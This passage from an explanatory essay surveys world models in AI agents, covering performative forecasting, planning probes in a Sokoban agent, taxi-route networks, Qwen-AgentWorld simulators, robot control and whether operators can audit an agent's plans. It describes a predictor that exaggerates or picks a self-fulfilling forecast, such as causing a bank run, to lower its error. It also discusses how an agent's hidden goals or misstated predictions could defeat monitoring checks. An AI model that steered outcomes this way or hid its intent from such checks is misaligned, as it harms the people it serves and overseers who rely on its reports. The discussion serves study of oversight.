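where the first term comes from the visitors' unpredictability and the second from the inaccuracy of the forecast.

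| Forecast | Share of visitors who watch | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.83 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

A forecast of 83% has the lowest error, even though it is almost 7 percentage points too high. The exaggeration lowers the error because it persuades more people to watch, which makes visitors easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such changes in error into *learning*, which means fitting the present data better, and *steering*, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Raising the forecast from 75% to 83% adds 0.007 to the error through a worse fit but removes 0.011 through steering.

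The consequences are more serious when there are several fixed points. Suppose a famous forecaster's prediction of a bank run would be accurate at either 10% or 98%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at the first and 0.02 at the second, so a forecaster that minimises its error would publish 98% and cause the run. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers procedures that choose a prediction while holding the outcome fixed, and then repeat. These also lead to accurate predictions, but the fixed point they reach depends on factors such as the starting prediction, and they do not select it for any goal.

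A predictor starts to steer when something selects its outputs for their effects. This could be a planner inside the system, a training process that rewards results, or a company that keeps whichever version performs best after release. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text involves none of these. Kulveit and colleagues predict that closing the loop would by itself give models a drive to change the world to match their predictions. This seems doubtful for the first of their three routes, which is training each model on text that includes its predecessor's output. That process is much like the video site's retraining, which leads to predictions that agree with their own effects but does not select for effects that make prediction easier. Reinforcement learning on tasks does select outputs for their effects, but it selects for effects that earn reward.

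But pretraining data come largely from people, who do steer toward goals. If a prompt describes a goal and explains that the usual method has stopped working, the likely continuation is to try another method, as a sensible person would. The network would then pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A system trained only to predict can therefore behave as an agent if it has learned to predict agents and somebody carries out its predictions. How well it does so depends on how well it imitates people in similar situations.

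### What a predictor must represent about its own actions

Such a system needs some way to tell which events it caused. An animal's brain can do this because its motor system sends copies of movement commands to the sensory areas, which can then discount the expected results. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues count this mechanism, called *corollary discharge*, among the foundations of a world model. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. The quickest way for this person to find themselves on the screens is to wave a hand.

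A system can recognise its own actions without knowing what other actions would do. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. An *environment model* predicts observations given actions, an *agent model* predicts actions given observations, and a *joint model* predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. For each kind, they define the smallest model that predicts perfectly, which puts two histories in the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

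Their main example works like a coin in a closed box. The agent can shake the box, which tosses the coin again, or wait, which leaves it alone. After either action, a sensor reports heads or tails with, say, 90% accuracy. The agent's fixed routine is to shake the box and then wait once. If the report after the wait is heads, it waits once more before starting again.

The agent model needs three states, one for each stage of the routine. The joint model needs five. One is for just before the agent shakes the box, when the coin's old position no longer matters. Two are for the first wait, when the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the last report. The other two are for the second wait, when that probability is 0.988 or 0.5.

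The environment model needs infinitely many states because it has to cover an agent that keeps waiting. Each report of heads raises the probability, from 0.9 to 0.988 to 0.9986 and so on, and each value gives a slightly different prediction of the next report. The routine never allows more than two waits in a row, so the joint model can leave out the states that only longer waits would reach.

Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to the actions that the agent might take at each point. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. In the example, the restricted model has the same five states plus a sixth that means "no prediction". It would enter the sixth state if the agent waited a third time.

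A network that learns to predict complete transcripts learns a joint model of the people who wrote them and the world they dealt with. It can predict the transcripts perfectly and still have no prediction for an action that none of those people would have taken. To choose among actions, it needs at least part of the environment model, including what would follow from actions it ends up rejecting. For example, the agent with the box can't work out whether a third wait would be worthwhile from a model that covers only its present routine.

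## How do the models inside current AI agents limit what they can do?

Researchers can often find out how much of an environment model a trained network has by reading and changing its internal state. In the best-known early case, published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, yet its internal state recorded the colour of the disc on each square. When the researchers changed this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. But keeping track of a board is easier than working out where a series of moves would lead, which an agent must do to plan.

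### Plans inside a model-free agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

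If the agent plans, these numbers should encode the direction from which it will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers trained *linear probes* to predict these answers. A probe scores each answer by multiplying the 32 numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. It has only 160 weights, so it can't do much planning of its own. Probes given the agent's internal state did far better than probes given only the board.

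The answers, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the agent started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did, as expected if it was still searching for a plan.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short path and a long path. In 200 the paths were for the agent, and in the other 200 they were for a box. The agent normally takes the short path. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's internal state at squares along the short path, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long path. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long path, and how often it did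 so when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

| Layer changed | Agent's own path | Same, random numbers | Path of the box | Same, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This kind of test can distinguish an agent that uses a model from a lookup table that only encodes one. The researchers marked only the first step of the long path, so the agent had to find the rest. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where random numbers worked more than half as often as the real ones.

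The arrows describe what the agent will do and what will happen to the boxes as a result, so they are closer to a joint model of agent and environment than to a full transition function. The agent abandons blocked routes, so it presumably also predicts some consequences of moves it never makes, but the evidence for this is a collection of examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether such agents learn to plan in every kind of environment.

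### Losing one's place on a good map

A system can also perform well with a much poorer model of its environment than its results suggest. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride lists a start and a destination, chosen from about 4,580 intersections, followed by moves such as "north" or "southwest". A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, and nearly every move it predicted was legal.

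Legal moves are weak evidence that a program has a world model, for much the same reason that an agent can meet goals about only the next step without one. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking which columns are full.

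They therefore compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation possible after one route should be possible after the other. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and a network trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the second network's rides contained streets with impossible directions, some of which crossed over others. The researchers also tested detours by replacing 1% of the first network's moves with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. Its share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%, and to 6% when they replaced 10% of moves.

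Othello networks showed the same pattern. A network trained on championship games predicted legal moves well but failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it. Another, trained on computer-generated games, continued to play almost perfectly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the taxi network that had learned from random wanderings. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed this internal position by subtracting the pattern for the current intersection and adding the pattern for another, the network chose the right move for the new location in 93% of test cases, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections. The network also has what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction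 of the destination. Without it, the network still makes legal moves but rarely reaches distant places.

The network makes mistakes when it misrepresents the taxi's position on this map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a move that would be legal there. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the proportion of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With frequent detours, the proportion that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

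This answers Vafa and colleagues for one network, but not for the two that learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes.

| Training data and network | Intersections located reliably | Streets recovered | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
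| Random wanderings, small network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Same, also predicting its next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The networks in the first two rows do have poor maps. Drivers who always take the shortest route rarely show where a wrong turn leads, so a network can predict their routes well without learning this.

The network in the last row uses a training method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), in which it also learns to predict its own next internal state. This improved the map by 13 percentage points but raised success with detours by only 1 point. The large network has a more accurate map of the streets than the small one it is compared with, yet it completes fewer rides because it loses track of its position about three times as often. So networks with a poor map could not cope with detours, but improving an already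 good map made little difference.

### Language-model agents that predict before they act

A language-model agent can write down its predictions, which makes them easier to check, but it may learn to write them without getting better at predicting. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) finds that agents trained only on the format of looking ahead learn to imitate foresight but don't reliably acquire it. Song (2026) adds, in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, that a model trained only on observation can predict recorded events accurately and still make errors about the agent's own actions, and that more data of the same kind would not remove those errors. The support-line model that mistook its own advice for a technician's had this problem.

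*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained specifically to predict the results of an agent's actions. The models receive the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, and predict the text that will come back, such as the output of a command, a page of search results or a description of the next screen on a phone. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment. A judge model compared the predictions with what the real environments had returned, and gave the larger model 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The larger model scored lowest on web searches, at 37.8, because it has to predict facts from pages that keep changing.

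An agent can practise inside such a model. Researchers used Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate about 4,000 computer environments and trained a smaller agent in them by reinforcement learning. They then tested the agent on everyday digital work, such as sorting email and managing files, and repeated the experiment with a less accurate simulator.

| Simulator used for practice | Accuracy of the simulator | Agent's score on Claw-Eval | Agent's score on QwenClawBench |
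|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger model | 58.7 | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Practice with the less accurate simulator barely helped, but practice with one that was 8 points more accurate clearly did. The information and instructions given to the simulator also mattered. On a test of work with several online services, practice with the same simulator raised an agent's score only from 21.5 to 24.6 when the simulator had few details about the environment it was imitating. The score rose to 33.8 when the team gave the simulator those details, such as database contents, and told it to introduce faults and withhold some results.

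Training in an unrealistic environment can even work better than training in the real one. The team trained one agent with a live search engine and another with a simulated engine that returned invented facts and never gave a full answer in its summaries. On real searches, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3 and the other scored 45.6. The simulation-trained agent had learned to open pages and read them, while the other had learned to rely on the summaries. A simulator can therefore train an agent well without modelling the world accurately, as long as it requires the right skills.

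The Qwen team also trained an agent to predict the results of actions without letting it take any. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on command-line tasks and from 64.5% to 67.9% on repairing real software. The predictions it wrote down during command-line tasks were correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Part of the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning in general, since the comparison is with the same agent before this training.

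In one example, a better prediction helped the agent set up a mailing list. The mail server kept rejecting messages to the list as addressed to an unknown user. Before the training, the agent predicted that the server would decide where to deliver a message before checking whether the recipient existed. It spent the rest of its time changing the delivery settings, and failed. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first. With the same commands available as before, it added the list to the table of known recipients, and the messages went through.

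Giving an agent a separate world model to consult has worked less well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues in which agents failed to use such a model for planning, because they had no good way to decide when to run a simulation or how to use the result.

### World models for robots

Developers have tried several ways to give robots the predictions they need about objects and their own movements. Zhu distinguishes three kinds of model by what they predict. The examples in the table come from the survey in *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

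| Kind of model | What it predicts | How an agent can use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-space | Future camera images | Try out actions in generated video | Cosmos, Genie 3 |
| Latent-space | A compressed internal state | Plan with it, or learn a policy inside it | V-JEPA 2, Dreamer 4 |
| World-action | Future observations and actions together | Carry out the predicted actions | DreamZero |

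Generating images forces a model to predict many details that don't matter for the task, such as the pattern on a tablecloth. A latent-space model can leave these out, but it may also leave out something the robot needs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a model can produce realistic video and still get hidden states or the effects of an action wrong.

In *WorldMAP* (2026), a study of robot navigation, a world model imagines views along possible routes and a slow planning system turns them into a path. This process worked better for producing training examples for a faster system than for controlling the robot directly. Long routes require imagined views that are consistent from many angles, which current models don't reliably produce, and even accurate views contain much that is irrelevant to finding the way.

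How much an agent gains from a better model also depends on its planner. In the door task, a check on implausible plans helped nearly as much as correcting the model's training labels. For the robots that traced circles, speed mattered more than accuracy.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

General-purpose language models have recently overtaken systems built for robots on at least some tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they held the first two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot-control architecture. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one such test, in which each language model wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the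 model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

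These scores measure control fairly directly, because the scenes vary and the task is to reach a specified outcome, but they are still rough. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would get ten out of ten about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on one task doesn't prove near-perfect control.

We can learn much less from the scores about the model inside the agent. An agent might fail at the laundry because it can't predict how the cloth will fold, see where the cloth is, or make the fingers grip. Success is also hard to interpret, since playing a melody may require little more than finding the right keys and pressing them in order. And some of what an agent learned from practice may be in its notes and code rather than in its network, so examining the network alone would miss it.

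量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF tests language models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time on the same robot. The arms and motors therefore can't have limited GPT-6 Astra to 19.6%, but the difference could still lie in perception, prediction or the choice of movements. To find out which, the researchers could ask each model to predict the result of a movement before making it, as the Qwen team did with commands. They could also secretly add weight to a kettle and see whether the model adjusts after one lift or only after many spills.

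### Could people check an agent's plans against its own model?

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can extract a world model from a sufficiently general agent's choices. They see a use for this in safety, because access to the model can help people predict the agent's behaviour and apply formal planning methods. For example, before letting an agent reorganise a company's files, an operator could run the agent's plan through the extracted model to check whether it predicts the loss of any backups.

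The first obstacle is scale. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an environment with 20 states. A company computer system with only 50 on/off settings would have more than 10^15 states, and asking one question about each would take about 36 years at a million questions a second. It is more practical to ask only about the few transitions that matter most, such as what a certain command does to the backups. The proof allows this because it requires the agent to be competent only at the goals used in the questions.

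But safety often depends on rare events, and the theorem's guarantee is weakest for those. Suppose a command destroys the backups with probability 0.001. For an agent with a failure rate of at most 10%, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.0001, a tenth of that probability, only if the failure rate holds for goals with about 222,000 sub-goals.

Even a perfectly extracted model would show only what the agent expects to happen. If the agent wrongly believes that a command is harmless, its plan will look harmless in the model, so the operator also needs an independent source of information. The model also wouldn't show what the agent is trying to achieve, because the method relies on the agent's responses to goals that the observer supplies. An agent that expects to lose the backups might regard the loss as a disaster, an acceptable side effect or its goal.

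The taxi network's map is accurate, so someone who checked a route against it would approve the route. But the network might then mistrack its location and turn onto a street that doesn't exist. The operator would need to know how the agent uses its model as well as what the model contains.

An extracted model can also become out of date. The agents in the humanoid test wrote notes during practice, and presumably had different expectations afterwards. An agent's expectations may also change when it reads a manual halfway through a job, or when its developers keep training it on its recent work. The operator would have to repeat the extraction whenever the agent learns something relevant, which could be every few minutes.

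Reading plans directly from the network, as Bush and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems because it shows what the agent is about to do. But they had to guess in advance which features the agent would represent. It also helped that the network's layers had the same layout as the grid, but a plan to repair a mail server has no obvious layout. An easier safeguard would be to make the agent state what it expects from each important action, and stop it if something else happens. With a success rate like the 78% in the Qwen experiment, the agent would be stopped often, and the stated prediction might not be the one it had acted on. The check also comes too late if the action can't be undone.

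### Is capability capped where nobody can learn the world?

If general agents need accurate world models, it seems that any agent will be limited in what it can do in a world that is too hard to model. Richens and colleagues list bounds on capability among the consequences of their theorem. The *Roadmap* similarly claims that the diversity of physical experience in the training data sets an upper limit on how well a system can generalise, and that a better architecture or more computing power only helps the system approach that limit.

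How far this is right depends on why the world is hard to learn. One possible reason is chance. Nobody can predict where the ball will land on a fair roulette wheel, but the transition function is easy to learn because every number has the same probability. The theorem compares an agent with the best possible agent, so an agent that knows these odds can meet the standard perfectly and still have no control over the ball. A better model would not remove that limit.

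Another reason is lack of data. If a machine fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, an agent would need about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The *Roadmap* points out that a fixed training dataset may contain no examples of the failures that matter most. The theorem limits performance across a range of goals, including bets on exactly how likely things are, but many useful goals don't depend on the missing knowledge. For example, an agent that doesn't know how often the machine fails can still switch it off before anybody opens it.

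The taxi experiments give some support to the claim about data, because the change from shortest routes to random wanderings made the largest difference to the map. But with the same data and a network of the same size, the additional training objective raised the proportion of streets recovered from 82% to 95%. The claim could still hold if the first network had not reached its ceiling, but this makes it hard to test, because a system's performance doesn't show whether it has reached its ceiling or only needs a better training method.

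An agent that keeps learning can also collect data that wasn't in its training set. Its training data then limits only what it can do when it starts, and the *Roadmap* calls for models that adapt to local conditions in real time. But an agent can't learn by trial and error if the first error is fatal, and it can't learn something that changes faster than it can gather evidence. Suppose each push opens a sticking door with a probability that changes after every 20 pushes. After 20 pushes, the agent can estimate a probability near 0.5 only to within about 0.2 either way, and by then the estimate is out of date. The agent can still get through by pushing until the door opens, but it can't guarantee that it will arrive on time.

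A task that no agent has learned yet may still be learnable. In XDOF's tests, earlier models failed to unfold a T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra later did it on the same kind of robot, so the earlier failures did not show that cloth was too unpredictable for agents to handle.
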